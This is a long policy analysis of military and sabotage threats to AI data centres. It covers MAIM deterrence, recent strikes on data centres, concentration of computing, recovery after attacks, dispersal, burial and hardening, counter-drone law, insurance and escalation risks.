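*p* × 100 > *C*

where *p* is its estimate of the chance that the project is dangerous and *C* is the cost of attacking. If attacking a city site costs 50, the government needs to be more than 50% sure. If attacking a desert site costs only 10, it needs to be just over 10% sure. A government that acted close to that threshold, with accurate estimates, would hit a harmless project almost nine times in ten.

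Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information could cause premature attacks, but blame the wider race for superintelligence rather than MAIM. They propose inspections of data centres and technical checks on where chips are. Remote campuses might suit this approach, since a few large, conspicuous sites are easier to inspect than many small ones. Owners worried about theft may resist, because inspectors would have to see enough to tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one.

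### What evidence could settle it

The attacks so far give little support to the idea that civilian use deters attackers. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Mint's *Decoded* reports that the strikes disrupted email, payments and navigation. The sites also housed three supercomputers. Ukraine later hit a data centre that Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, was still building. In March, US and Israeli forces reportedly struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one linked to the Revolutionary Guards, according to SMEX, a digital-rights group.

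Retaliation alone would not make the Yandex strikes lawful, because the 1977 protocol, quoted in another Just Security analysis, bans attacking civilian objects in reprisal. The Yandex sites may have contributed to Russia's war effort, but Ukraine would need to show that they did.

Clancy and Naugle (2026) note in *AI Sovereignty* that Stargate UAE, the desert campus that Iran threatened by name, was not hit. This is only weak evidence that remote campuses are less attractive targets, because Iran's threat was conditional. The campus was also unfinished, though the Sberbank strike shows that being unfinished does not guarantee safety.

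We can't learn much from the absence of remote campuses from the list, because there are so few of them. If they made up 5% of the plausible targets and attackers chose at random, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the ten attacks would be on a remote campus (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

The attacker's motive probably matters more than these totals can show. A government that wants to disrupt daily life or retaliate for a similar attack will prefer a site that serves banks and phones, and would gain little from hitting an off-grid training campus. A government that fears a particular AI project will look for the cluster doing the training, wherever it is. The attacks so far fit the first motive better, so we can learn little from them about the attack that MAIM is supposed to deter.

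Evidence about that attack would have to come from exercises. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, recommends an exercise on American intervention against a Chinese effort to build AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Participants would explore what might prompt Washington to act and which methods it could use. The passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describe missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous option, after sabotage and cyberattack, though the article makes the report sound like a call for air strikes.

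Such an exercise could test the effect of isolation. Organisers would give every team the same intelligence about a rival's project, but tell half that the data centre was in a city and half that it was in a desert. They would compare how many teams in each group chose to bomb it, and how certain those teams were that the project was dangerous. To reliably detect a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of teams choosing to bomb, they would need about 80 teams in each group, far more than a normal war game has. A survey of officials could reach that sample size more cheaply. Neither method would put real lives at stake, so the results would be better for comparing the two locations than for predicting how often a government would attack.

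## How much computing an attack removes, and for how long

A government's gain from bombing a campus depends on how much computing is there and how soon the owner could replace it. The largest campus today probably holds about 5% of US AI computing, and at recent growth rates the country would make up that loss in about three weeks. The loss could hurt the company using the campus far more. No attack has yet removed a measurable share of any country's AI computing, so these estimates rest on Epoch AI's counts of chips and sites, on arithmetic, and on a model of strikes against the United States and China.

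### How concentrated AI computing is

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. In late November 2026, it was tracking 99 AI data centres whose computers could together draw 15.7 GW. The five largest, all in the United States, accounted for 4.4 GW, or 28%.

The tracked sites hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing installed since 2022 is in the United States. If computing is roughly proportional to power, that gives:

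- the five largest sites' share of the world total: 0.28 × 0.46 ≈ 13%
- their share of the US total: 13 ÷ 72 ≈ 18%
- the share of the US total at Colossus 2, the largest: about 5%

The 46% could be anywhere from 30% to 79%, so the five sites could account for 12% to 31% of the US total.

Computing seems to be becoming more concentrated in the largest sites. In November 2025, Epoch AI found that 13 large US sites held about 15% of the world total, and a year later five hold nearly as much. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world total grew 2.6 times in the past year. If both rates continued, the largest site's share would grow by about a quarter each year.

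A "site" in these figures can include several buildings up to about 10 km apart, so destroying one site may take many warheads. A solar campus 7.8 km across would count as a single site.

China has about 10% of the world's AI computing, but *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that only three of the 60 largest sites were Chinese in July. China's sites are small, but because its total is also small, a single site can hold a significant share of it. An Alibaba site had about 130,000 H100 equivalents in January, when China probably had about 2 million. That was a slightly larger share than Colossus 2 now has of US computing. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's AI computing at the end of 2025, and their owners have good reason to hide them. An attacker would therefore know less about where the rest of China's computing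 is.

Companies' computing is much more concentrated than countries' computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing each leading developer was using at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, was using about 615,000 H100 equivalents, roughly 550,000 of them in its two Memphis data centres. Anthropic was using about 1.2 million, with around 500,000 on one Amazon campus in Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, and its largest dedicated site held only about 14% of that.

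These shares have changed since, partly because rivals now rent from each other. Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's first Memphis data centre and part of the second. Renting in more places makes a company less dependent on any one site, but one attack can then hurt several companies.

### Why a training run stops with its site

In a large training run, each chip works on part of the model or part of the data. At the end of every step, which usually takes seconds, the chips exchange results and update the model weights together. None can start the next step until the exchange is complete, so if one data hall goes offline, the chips in the others have to wait.

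Suppose a training run uses ten halls, and each is working 99% of the time. If the halls fail independently, all ten are working about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Operators keep spare machines ready for this reason, and can restart from a checkpoint on fewer chips after losing one hall. They can't restart on site if an attack has cut power or cooling to the whole campus.

The company then has to move the run, if it can find enough chips elsewhere. The second-largest site by computing has about 70% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest. If an attack destroyed Colossus 2 halfway through a 90-day run, the remaining 45 days of work would take about 65 days at the second-largest site, plus the time needed to move. That site would also have to stop its existing work.

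A company could often make up for lost computing by interrupting other work. OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving users, so it could have moved chips from serving users to research, though service would have become slower or more limited. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. Many experiments are small enough to run at other sites, so losing the largest campus would delay the next big model more than research in general.

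### The recovery arithmetic

A country that keeps building can recover quickly even from enormous losses. Call its capacity at the moment of the attack 1, and suppose it would have doubled every year. After *t* years it would have been 2ᵗ. If the attack destroys a fraction *f* but all new construction goes ahead as planned, the country has 2ᵗ − *f* instead. Its lag *L* is the number of years since it would have reached that level without the attack:

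2ᵗ⁻ᴸ = 2ᵗ − *f*

*L* = −log₂(1 − *f* × 2⁻ᵗ)

The table gives the lag in years. The last two rows are roughly the shares of US computing at the five largest sites and at the largest one.

| Share destroyed | At once | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 18% | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The lag shrinks because the country adds as much computing in the first year as it had before the attack, and twice that amount in the second. The destroyed chips become a small part of a much larger total, even if nobody replaces them.

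Computing capacity has recently more than doubled each year. If it grows 2.6-fold a year, losing 90% of it would cause a lag of 2.4 years immediately after the loss, 0.44 years one year later and 0.15 years two years later. Epoch AI reports some signs that growth is slowing, but they are not statistically significant.

Capacity recovers sooner than delayed work does, because the country also loses the computing the destroyed chips would have done in the meantime. If capacity was doubling every year, a 90% loss would remove 62% of the computing the country would have done in the first year after the attack. A project that needed exactly the amount of computing originally expected that year would take about 19 months instead of 12. After a 5% loss, it would finish about nine days late.

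The result depends most on the assumption that construction continues. If the attack also stopped the supply of new chips, capacity would stay at 1 − *f* and the lag would grow by one year each year. For a 90% loss, the lag would be 4.3 years one year after the attack and 5.3 years a year later. If the attack instead halved all later construction, the lag for the same loss would be 1.7 years one year after the attack and would eventually settle at about one year instead of shrinking towards zero.

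Damage to chip factories is the most obvious way this could happen, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain. It expects Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing as Nvidia this year, so China could not easily make up for lost imports.

Other shortages would slow recovery. In Clancy and Naugle's model of national AI power, growth depends on chips, electricity, water and skilled staff, which each take a different amount of time to expand. A country with plenty of new chips could still lack the electricity to run them. This is a particular concern for off-grid campuses, whose builders already have to wait for turbines. An attack that destroyed many power plants at once would lengthen that wait, although solar sites would avoid it.

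Some of the assumptions are too pessimistic. The formula treats every destroyed site as permanently lost, but the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The owner of a destroyed site would also still have the land, permits and fibre route.

### Delay, not denial

A researcher published a much more detailed model in 2026 to find out whether missile strikes could keep the United States or China from developing superintelligence. The answer matters for MAIM, the proposed form of deterrence through sabotage, because a threat to destroy data centres would deter little if the owner could soon rebuild them.

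The model begins with the amount of effective compute needed to train an AI system of a given ability. Effective compute accounts for improvements in software, so if a better algorithm halves the calculations needed, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. The projected growth in chips comes from the *Compute Forecast* of AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Each country's share of chips and their distribution within it come mainly from Epoch AI's data. China's share of the world's computing starts at 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the attack as imports and smuggling decline.

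Chips also affect how quickly software improves, because researchers need them for experiments and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do research. The model removes some of a country's chips, recalculates both kinds of progress, and compares the date the country reaches the target with the date it would have reached it otherwise.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
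| Minimal | Either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain | Little delay from data centres alone; nearly ten times as much at most from the supply chain |
| Medium | Both together | Similar maximum delay, but later attacks remain effective |
| Maximal | 90% of existing computing, then 90% of all new computing every month | The longest delay |

Destroying 50% to 90% of existing computing has little effect because new construction soon outweighs the loss, as the recovery formula suggests. Attacks on chip factories work best early, when most of the chips a country will need don't exist yet. But an early attack is also the hardest to justify, because there is less evidence then that the project is dangerous.

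The author expects strikes to delay a country by roughly one to five years, but not to stop it. In every scenario where the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, the delay was three years or less. Even these delays would require hitting several dozen targets on the territory of a nuclear power, many of which have more than one building to destroy.

The defender can recover part of the loss by giving the surviving chips to one developer. In the model, the government gives 90% of them to the leading company, which uses them only for research. This nearly offsets the medium attack's effect. After an attack on the supply chain alone, it can leave the leading company with more computing than it would have had in peacetime.

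Reallocating the surviving computing could offset even a large loss for one company's research. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI used about 11% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. If all of that was in the United States, it was about 15% of the US total, and the half used for research was about 7.5%. If an attack had then destroyed 90% of US computing and OpenAI's research had received 90% of what was left, it would have had 9% of the original total, more than before the attack.

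### Testing the model's assumptions

That calculation treats all chips as interchangeable. After an attack on the largest sites, the surviving chips would be of different makes, and most would be scattered among smaller sites. They could run experiments and AI researchers, but combining them for one huge training run would be difficult. The government would also be taking chips from hospitals, banks and shops. But it would have few owners to deal with, since five cloud companies held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

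The model's several dozen targets look too few to remove 90% of US computing at present. If all 99 of Epoch AI's tracked sites were in the United States, they would hold about 64% of US computing (46 ÷ 72), so an attacker could hit every one and fall well short of 90%. At the top of Epoch AI's range for its coverage, however, the same sites could hold nearly all US computing. The model's target count may become more realistic if computing becomes more concentrated, especially if developers move most new computing to a few remote campuses.

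The assumption that construction would continue after an attack is harder to defend. The model's author acknowledges that an attack would frighten off investors and insurers, and suggests that governments might pay instead. That would be very expensive, since spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, equivalent to about 3% of US economic output. In June, Epoch AI projected that investment by the five largest cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to borrow to keep building at this pace. Work on most large projects in the Gulf continued after the strikes there, but those strikes had not destroyed dozens of sites.

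The model may also overestimate how much an attack would destroy. At one AWS site in the UAE, the early count was 19 racks out of action, although the whole building was offline. Chips that survive in a building without power or cooling can't be used until someone repairs the building or moves the chips. They are still worth saving, because servers and network equipment account for $26 billion of the estimated $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. A country that could move surviving chips into spare halls would recover faster than in the model. Those halls would need power, however, and an off-grid campus has little to spare if its own power plant is damaged.

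The least certain part of the model is how much software progress depends on chips. Losing chips matters less than the model predicts if AI systems can improve algorithms with few experiments, and more if experiments are the main constraint on research. The model also leaves out the war that might follow. A country hit by dozens of missiles might retaliate against the attacker's data centres, which would delay both sides.

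Some of these doubts would raise the estimate of one to five years and others would lower it, so it is only a rough guide. It is more certain that destroying one campus, remote or not, is a poor way to hold back a whole country, because that finding depends only on fast growth and continued construction. Such an attack could still stop a particular project at a critical moment.

### A few giant campuses or many small sites

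An owner can reduce the damage from one attack by dividing computing among more sites. The table compares two ways of arranging 5 GW of off-grid solar computing. The figures are based on yearly doubling, 15 acres per megawatt, and 30 guards and two fibre routes per site.

| | Five sites of 1 GW | Fifty sites of 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Computing lost with one site | 20% | 2% |
| Immediate lag | 3.9 months | 11 days |
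| Total boundary | 156 km | 493 km |
| Guards employed | 150 | 1,500 |
| Fibre routes | 10 | 100 |

Spare transformers, repair crews and experienced technicians are a bigger obstacle than guards because they are scarcer, and the owner of fifty sites would have to share them over much longer distances. Hiring 1,500 guards at $100,000 each would cost $150 million a year, less than 0.1% of the roughly $190 billion that 5 GW of AI data centres would cost to build.

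Dispersing computing among more sites lowers the average loss only if it makes each site less worth attacking. If each site still had a 4% chance of being destroyed in a year, the owner would lose 4% of its computing on average whether it had five sites or fifty. The chance of losing at least one site would rise from 18% with five to 87% with fifty. But with fifty sites, the owner would almost certainly never lose half of its computing in one year, provided that the attacks were independent.

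Spreading computing across many sites probably limits the loss from a sabotage team, which can reach only one or two sites before the others are on alert. In peacetime it should also discourage a government that wants a limited strike, because destroying half of the computing would mean hitting 25 places instead of two or three. An attack that large would be hard to present as anything short of war.

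Dispersal works less well against an enemy with many cheap drones. Suppose an attacker has 100 drones and the defender can afford good air defences at only one site. If all the computing is on one large campus and its defences stop 94% of the drones, six will hit it. If the computing is spread across 50 undefended sites, the attacker can send two drones to each, and none will be shot down. A large campus is a more valuable target, but the expense of defending it is easier to justify.

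### The case for edge computing

Edge computing takes dispersal much further by placing many small data centres close to the people or machines that use them. Wolde-Lule argues in *Datacentres are a great target and AZs don't help* that the Gulf strikes made edge computing a matter of security as well as speed. Small modular units can have their own power and cooling, can keep working when the surrounding network fails, and take weeks to install, compared with 18 months for a conventional data hall. Destroying one does not disable a region. Wolde-Lule rejects missile defence for large data centres because it leaves everything in one place.

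Wolde-Lule is a director of Prism Power Group, a company in the data-centre industry, but the argument for edge units is sound for services such as payments, which can run in many places at once. It is weaker in a country as small as the UAE, where drones could reach all the units. Wolde-Lule also points out that data-localisation laws can force companies to keep backups in the same region as the original data. Edge units would not solve that unless some were abroad.

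Edge sites could also run large AI models. The 2 terabytes of weights in a trillion-weight model would fit in the memory of about 25 H100 chips. The chips would draw roughly 35 kilowatts, which a container-sized unit could handle. But each unit would hold a complete copy of the weights, so if a company had 1,000 units, a thief could steal the weights from any of them. Edge computing therefore suits models whose weights are already public better than a company's most valuable models.

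Placing small computing units near users gives up the main humanitarian advantage of a remote campus, because the units are close to homes and an attack on them would endanger more bystanders. It also has no advantage for training, which needs fast links between chips.

### Training across campuses in 2025 and 2026

Training one model on several large campuses is a compromise between a single giant site and thousands of small ones. *Data Centers 2026* describes it as a growing focus for the industry. Its leading examples are Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, each with several campuses that do both AI and ordinary cloud work. SemiAnalysis puts the Columbus cluster at more than 1 GW, about half of it for AI.

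Campuses grouped around one city can exchange data quickly, and a fire or power failure at one should not affect the others. This arrangement offers less protection against a military attack, as the loss of two AWS zones in the UAE showed.

China has linked sites over much greater distances. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a network, switched on in December 2025, that connects 40 cities with about 55,000 km of optical fibre and is said to reach 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl is a vendor, and the efficiency figure means little unless the task is known, because splitting one training run between cities is much harder than sending them separate jobs.

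If a split run really could reach 98% of the speed of a single-site run, splitting would add only about 1.8 days to a 90-day run. If an attack destroyed a campus holding all the chips halfway through the run, and the company had no others to rent, it might wait six months for replacements. If the chips were instead divided equally among four campuses and one was destroyed, the other three could finish the last 45 days of work in 60, a delay of 15 days.

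Splitting the run across four campuses also gives an attacker four places to hit. If each campus has the same chance *p* of being destroyed during the run, the expected delay is 180*p* days for one campus and about 4 × 15*p* = 60*p* days for four. Splitting cuts the expected delay by 120*p* days but makes the run 1.8 days longer, so it saves time overall if *p* is above 1.5%. At 90% efficiency, the run would take ten days longer and the threshold would be about 8%. Few companies in a country at peace would put the chance of losing a campus in three months that high, though a company building in the Gulf might.

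## Hardening, burying and guarding remote sites

An operator that keeps its chips on one campus has to protect them there. No attack has tested protection at a remote, off-grid data centre, so the evidence comes from builders' and insurers' prices, engineering calculations, US law, and the UAE's plans since the Iranian strikes. An operator could afford most protective measures for the data halls, but none for 61 square kilometres of solar panels.

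### Concrete and distance

A reinforced roof protects mainly against small drones and flying fragments. An owner can't count on it to stop a ballistic missile. Nobody seems to have published the price of such a roof for an AI data hall, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the halls of a 1 GW campus have 3 million square feet of floor (about 280,000 square metres), all on one level:

- concrete, half a metre thick: 280,000 × 0.5 = 140,000 cubic metres
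- cost at an assumed $1,000 per cubic metre, including steel: $140 million
- share of the campus's $38 billion cost: about 0.4%

The slab would weigh about 1.2 tonnes per square metre, so the building would also need stronger columns and foundations. An owner can build these into a new hall fairly cheaply, but adding them to a working one would be slow and disruptive.

Cooling equipment is harder to shield because it needs a constant flow of outside air. Walls with gaps can stop fragments from the side, but the top has to stay mostly open. Spare coolers and valves that isolate a leaking section may help an operator more than shielding. Even if the roof had protected every rack, Amazon's first UAE building could not have kept running without power and cooling.

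A solar campus has plenty of room to put its halls far apart, but spacing them out lengthens the inner fence. If the halls and shared power equipment fill one square of two square kilometres, the fence around them is 5.7 km long. Ten separate squares with the same total area need 17.9 km of fence, about three times as much, and guards and short-range air defences have to cover ten places. Where sabotage is the main threat, it is probably better to use moderate spacing, enough to stop a fire from spreading. An owner who expects missiles has more reason to accept the longer fence.

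### What burial costs

Burying the halls protects against larger warheads. Jones reports that a new nuclear-hardened bunker for a data centre costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice as much as building above ground. For 3 million square feet, the extra cost would be at least $3 billion, or 8% of the campus's cost. The figures come from Larry Hall, whose Kansas company sells bunkers, mostly for facilities smaller than a city block.

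Hall expects an underground data centre to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction. They also expect the total cost to reach several hundred billion dollars. By their estimate, if a large site normally takes two years, an underground one would take six to ten.

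The gap exists partly because Hall is pricing commercial shelters, while Hendrycks and his co-authors are thinking of the world's largest supercomputer, buried deep enough to survive a superpower's missiles. Both sides also have a stake in the answer, since Hall profits if burial looks practical and the argument for MAIM is stronger if it doesn't. *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't show how its figures were derived.

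On either estimate, the delay could cost more than the bunker itself. SemiAnalysis expects a gigawatt of inference to bring in $100 billion a year. Even if it brought in a tenth of that, a one-year delay would cost about three times as much as Hall's bunker. At the recent growth rate, the world's AI computing would also multiply by 46 in four years. The owner could install newer and more efficient chips when the bunker opened, but the power and cooling systems would still follow a much older design. Hendrycks and his co-authors add that enlarging an underground site later would be prohibitively difficult.

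Smaller bunkers make more sense. The cheapest one Hall's company has priced is an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker for $45 million, or about $830 per square foot. At the density assumed above, it would hold about 18 MW of computing, which is far too little for a leading training run but enough for a small emergency inference service. A vault for checkpoints and encryption keys could be even smaller. Jones quotes a computer scientist who considers copying data to another region the cheapest way to protect it, and a buried copy on the same campus would be useful only in addition to that remote copy.

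### Why the heat and the panels stay outside

Almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. A buried 1 GW hall therefore has to get rid of about 1 GW of heat continuously, far more than the surrounding rock could carry away. If dry coolers warm the outside air by 15°C, the volume of air they need each second is

*V* = *P* ÷ (*ρ* × *c* × Δ*T*) = 1,000,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1.0 × 15) ≈ 56,000 cubic metres

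where *P* is the heat in kilowatts, *ρ* is the density of air in kilograms per cubic metre, *c* is the heat that warms a kilogram of air by one degree, in kilojoules, and Δ*T* is the temperature rise. That is about 22 Olympic swimming pools of air every second. At a speed of five metres per second, the air would need openings totalling about 11,000 square metres, or one and a half football pitches. Evaporative towers need less air, but they also have to stand in the open.

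The panels have to stay outside too, so burial does not hide the campus from satellites. Burial therefore protects the chips much better than it protects the service. If an attack destroyed the coolers, the buried computers would have to shut down within minutes. But the computing equipment makes up most of the campus's cost, and AI chips are scarce. An owner whose chips survived would only need to replace coolers, transformers and panels, some of which could already be in storage.

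A buried tank of cold water could make the shutdown safer. Warming a cubic metre of water by 20°C absorbs about 84 megajoules, so a full 1 GW load would need around 12 cubic metres a second. Ten minutes of cooling would take about 7,100 cubic metres, or roughly three Olympic pools. With batteries to run the computers and pumps, ten minutes should be long enough to save a checkpoint and switch the chips off in order.

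### The UAE's redesign

The UAE is the only country known to be redesigning a very large AI campus because of the Gulf strikes. A Reuters report of 11 September, published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), cites six people familiar with the plans. The government originally wanted all 5 GW on one 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi, but four of the six said the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country.

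Officials are considering putting some of the data halls underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, including military data, inside mountains. Three people said the redesign included drone and missile interceptors and electronic jammers. A fourth expected blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

None of this is final. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a new plan, or how the changes would affect costs and completion dates. G42 said work was progressing as planned and it reviewed the details continuously. The first phase, the $30 billion, 1 GW Stargate UAE cluster, should stay where it is, with some added protection against air attack. Construction had already started, and the first 200 MW was due to begin operating this year. The government seems more willing to change sites that are still only planned, which are also much cheaper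 to change.

Warner (2026) reports in *UAE infrastructure moves underground* that Dubai's new main airport may also have some underground facilities.

The UAE's plans would be hard to apply to an off-grid solar campus. At 15 acres per megawatt, 5 GW of solar-powered computing would cover about 300 square kilometres, nearly 12 times the area of the original Abu Dhabi site. Interceptors might protect all of the Abu Dhabi site but only the core of the solar campus. Mountains are a poor place for large solar fields, so a data hall inside a mountain would probably get its power by cable from panels or a power station elsewhere. An attacker could stop the computers by cutting the cable, although the chips would survive.

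### Building on military land

The US Army is offering companies land on its bases, which is another form of protection. It has chosen the investment firm Carlyle to negotiate for 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data-centre company CyrusOne for 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to its announcement, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*. The companies would pay to build, run and eventually remove the data centres. The Army expects the first to begin operating in the 2027 fiscal year and the second in 2029, but neither deal was final at the time of the announcement.

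In November 2026 the Army invited proposals for nine more bases. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that the leases would last 25 years and that companies have until 18 January 2027 to apply. The Army prefers a power plant and a data centre together. It will consider a power plant alone, but not a data centre alone. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that developers must also be able to keep the base powered for 14 days if the public grid fails.

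The plots are too small for large solar campuses. Solar power needs 15 to 25 acres per megawatt of computing, so the Fort Bliss land would support only 55 to 92 MW. A gas plant of more than 1 GW would fit on the same land, because gas needs only about one acre per megawatt. A solar developer would have to use far more of the base or put panels on neighbouring land, outside the Army's fence.

A military base helps most against intruders on the ground, because it already has gates, patrols and armed people. It may also have equipment to stop drones. ExecutiveGov's *DroneSec Lands DOW JIATF-401 UxS Threat Intel Contract* describes ten contracts, worth up to $4.15 billion in total, for defending important military sites in the United States against drones. A lease does not by itself extend that protection to a private building, so a developer would want the contract to require it.

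The disadvantage is that an enemy may attack the base. Reuters' sources placed Stargate UAE near an air base that hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. The 14-day rule also creates a legal problem, because a power plant that keeps a base running during a war has a much weaker claim to be a civilian object than one that serves only a commercial data centre. Military land therefore protects better against a saboteur in peacetime than against a state already at war with the United States.

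### Who may stop a drone

In the United States, data centre owners may build walls, but federal aviation and communications laws generally forbid them from shooting down or jamming drones, even if they run critical infrastructure (CBS News, *Sen. Tom Cotton pushes bill to allow drones to be stopped*). The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defence law for the 2026 fiscal year, extended counter-drone powers to state and local agencies (Mondaq, *Drones And National Security*, 2026).

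| Who | May they disable a drone? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain federal agencies | Yes | Only for the purposes and places that federal law covers |
| State and local police | Yes, if it poses a credible threat | Federal training, approved equipment, and a report within 48 hours |
| The site's own guards | Generally no | Cotton's bill would allow it at designated sites, after federal training |

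State and local powers to stop drones are of little use to a remote site unless trained officers are already there, because a drone could arrive long before rural police did. Few officers have the training. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, report that only 46 agencies had trained staff by July. The country has roughly 18,000 police agencies. The FBI has only one training centre for this work, in Alabama, and the Chamber wants the government to open more.

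Senator Cotton's bill, proposed in April 2026, fits isolated sites better because it would give the power to people already on the premises. It would provide $250 million for equipment over five years. The resulting $50 million a year for the whole country is less than the $80.5 million that ExecutiveGov reports for one order of counter-drone equipment for an Air Force command. The bill requires the Department of Homeland Security to include nuclear plants, key substations and grid control centres. The department could add data centres, but it would not have to include off-grid campuses.

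The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed letting site owners request no-fly zones for drones. According to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Regulation to Enable Companies to Request Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026), an owner would have to show that an attack could have a "debilitating impact" on a region or the country. A zone would give the owner no new power to detect or stop a drone. It might keep hobbyists away, which would make it easier to tell whether the remaining drones are threats, but it would not deter an attacker who is willing to break the law.

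A training campus could have trouble meeting the "debilitating impact" test, and the federal rule on state and local powers defines critical infrastructure in similar terms. A site that runs hospital systems could easily meet such a test. But the country could quickly replace the computing at even its largest training campus, so the owner would probably have to argue that the site has military or strategic importance.

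Jamming can disrupt the radar, communications and satellite navigation of passing airliners, as DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) explains. Such risks to other people are one reason the law restricts it. In November, five federal departments agreed on a common process for testing and deploying counter-drone equipment, with the FAA checking its safety. Approval might be easier in a desert with little low-level air traffic, although airliners still fly over deserts. Jamming also does little against a drone that needs neither a radio link nor satellite navigation.

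Forbes reports that Gulf governments are more willing to let companies jam or intercept drones. In the United States, Uptime Institute's *Drones over data centers* (2026) describes the legal limits on owners as severe, but notes that data centres have publicly reported very few drone incidents.

### Insurance and the bill for air defence

Owners who rely on insurance instead of physical protection need to buy separate cover for war and terrorism, which standard commercial property policies typically exclude, according to Lockton's *Physical damage and business interruption*. In the United States, a federal programme requires insurers to offer terrorism cover. Simmons & Simmons' *Conflict and geopolitical instability* also reports that most property policies exclude war, and that specialist insurers sell cover for it.

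Who pays for an attack can depend on how a policy's exclusions are worded. Many policies exclude "hostile or warlike action" by a government. In Hart Energy (2026), a law firm argues that owners in Gulf states that are not parties to the war may have a credible case against applying the exclusion to Iran's strikes. Covert sabotage would be even harder to resolve, because if nobody could prove whether a government, a terrorist group or an angry employee had damaged a transformer, the owner might not know which policy covered it.

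Separate war cover for Gulf property cost 6–8% of the property's value in April, compared with well below 1% in peacetime, according to an S&P Global Ratings estimate cited in Business Insurance's *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (2026). If that is a yearly price, a $38 billion campus would pay between $2.3 billion and $3.0 billion a year. The top of that range equals the minimum extra cost of Hall's bunker. A Gulf owner who could get a large discount for burying the halls might recover the construction cost within several years, though not the revenue lost to delay. In Nevada, where war cover should cost far less, a discount would save little.

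The owner may also be unable to buy enough insurance. The insurance broker Aon (2026) offers data-centre owners up to $5 billion of cover for construction, property damage and lost business, but only up to $1 billion for terrorism. For a $38 billion campus, those limits are about 13% and 3% of the cost. An owner can combine several insurers, and one attack would rarely destroy a whole campus, but a company that builds at this scale is likely to bear much of the risk itself.

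Air defence is cheap compared with such a campus. Reinvantage's *Cloud cover* (2026) reports that Poland is spending $4.2 billion on 18 counter-drone batteries, or about $233 million each. One battery would add 0.6% to the cost of a 1 GW site, excluding crew wages. For an American company, legal authority is a bigger obstacle than money. CSIS notes that technology companies have strong security teams but no armies or air defences.

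Some analysts want the state to defend data centres. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) argues that the United States should treat them as national defence assets. Jesse Marks, whom Jones quotes, compares them to the refineries and desalination plants that Gulf states already defend. The comparison suits a state-backed project such as the UAE's, since the country's national security adviser controls G42. It works less well in the United States, where taxpayers would be protecting the property of some of the world's richest companies.

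The US government also lacks the missiles to defend many data centres. If the Army divided the 827 Patriot interceptors it may have had in July among the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, each would get about eight, with none left for cities or bases. The Pentagon has asked for $20.6 billion for counter-drone systems in the 2027 fiscal year, but Mondaq reports that this is for military assets and bases, and that most of the wider drone budget depends on a separate law. It may work best for companies to pay for concrete, sensors and trained guards, while the government keeps control of long-range missiles and decides which few sites should get them.

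### Whether a fortress alarms rivals

Heavy protection could also provoke the attack it is meant to survive. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to missile defence in the Cold War. Each superpower feared that a rival protected from retaliation might strike first, and in 1972 the two signed a treaty limiting such defences. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar agreements not to fortify huge AI data centres, and warn that even a rumour of fortification could alarm a rival.

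A buried campus would be especially alarming because it takes so long to build. A rival that saw the excavation would know it had only a few years before the project became much harder to stop, and so would have a reason to act early, when it knew least about the site's purpose.

One reply is that most of the measures described here would not stop a superpower. Concrete roofs, fences and interceptor drones protect against saboteurs, terrorists and cheap drones, but a state with advanced missiles could still destroy the site. Its threat to do so would remain credible, so these defences would not upset the balance that MAIM relies on. The 1972 treaty is a helpful precedent because it limited missile defences without banning them completely and did not restrict ordinary defences against aircraft.

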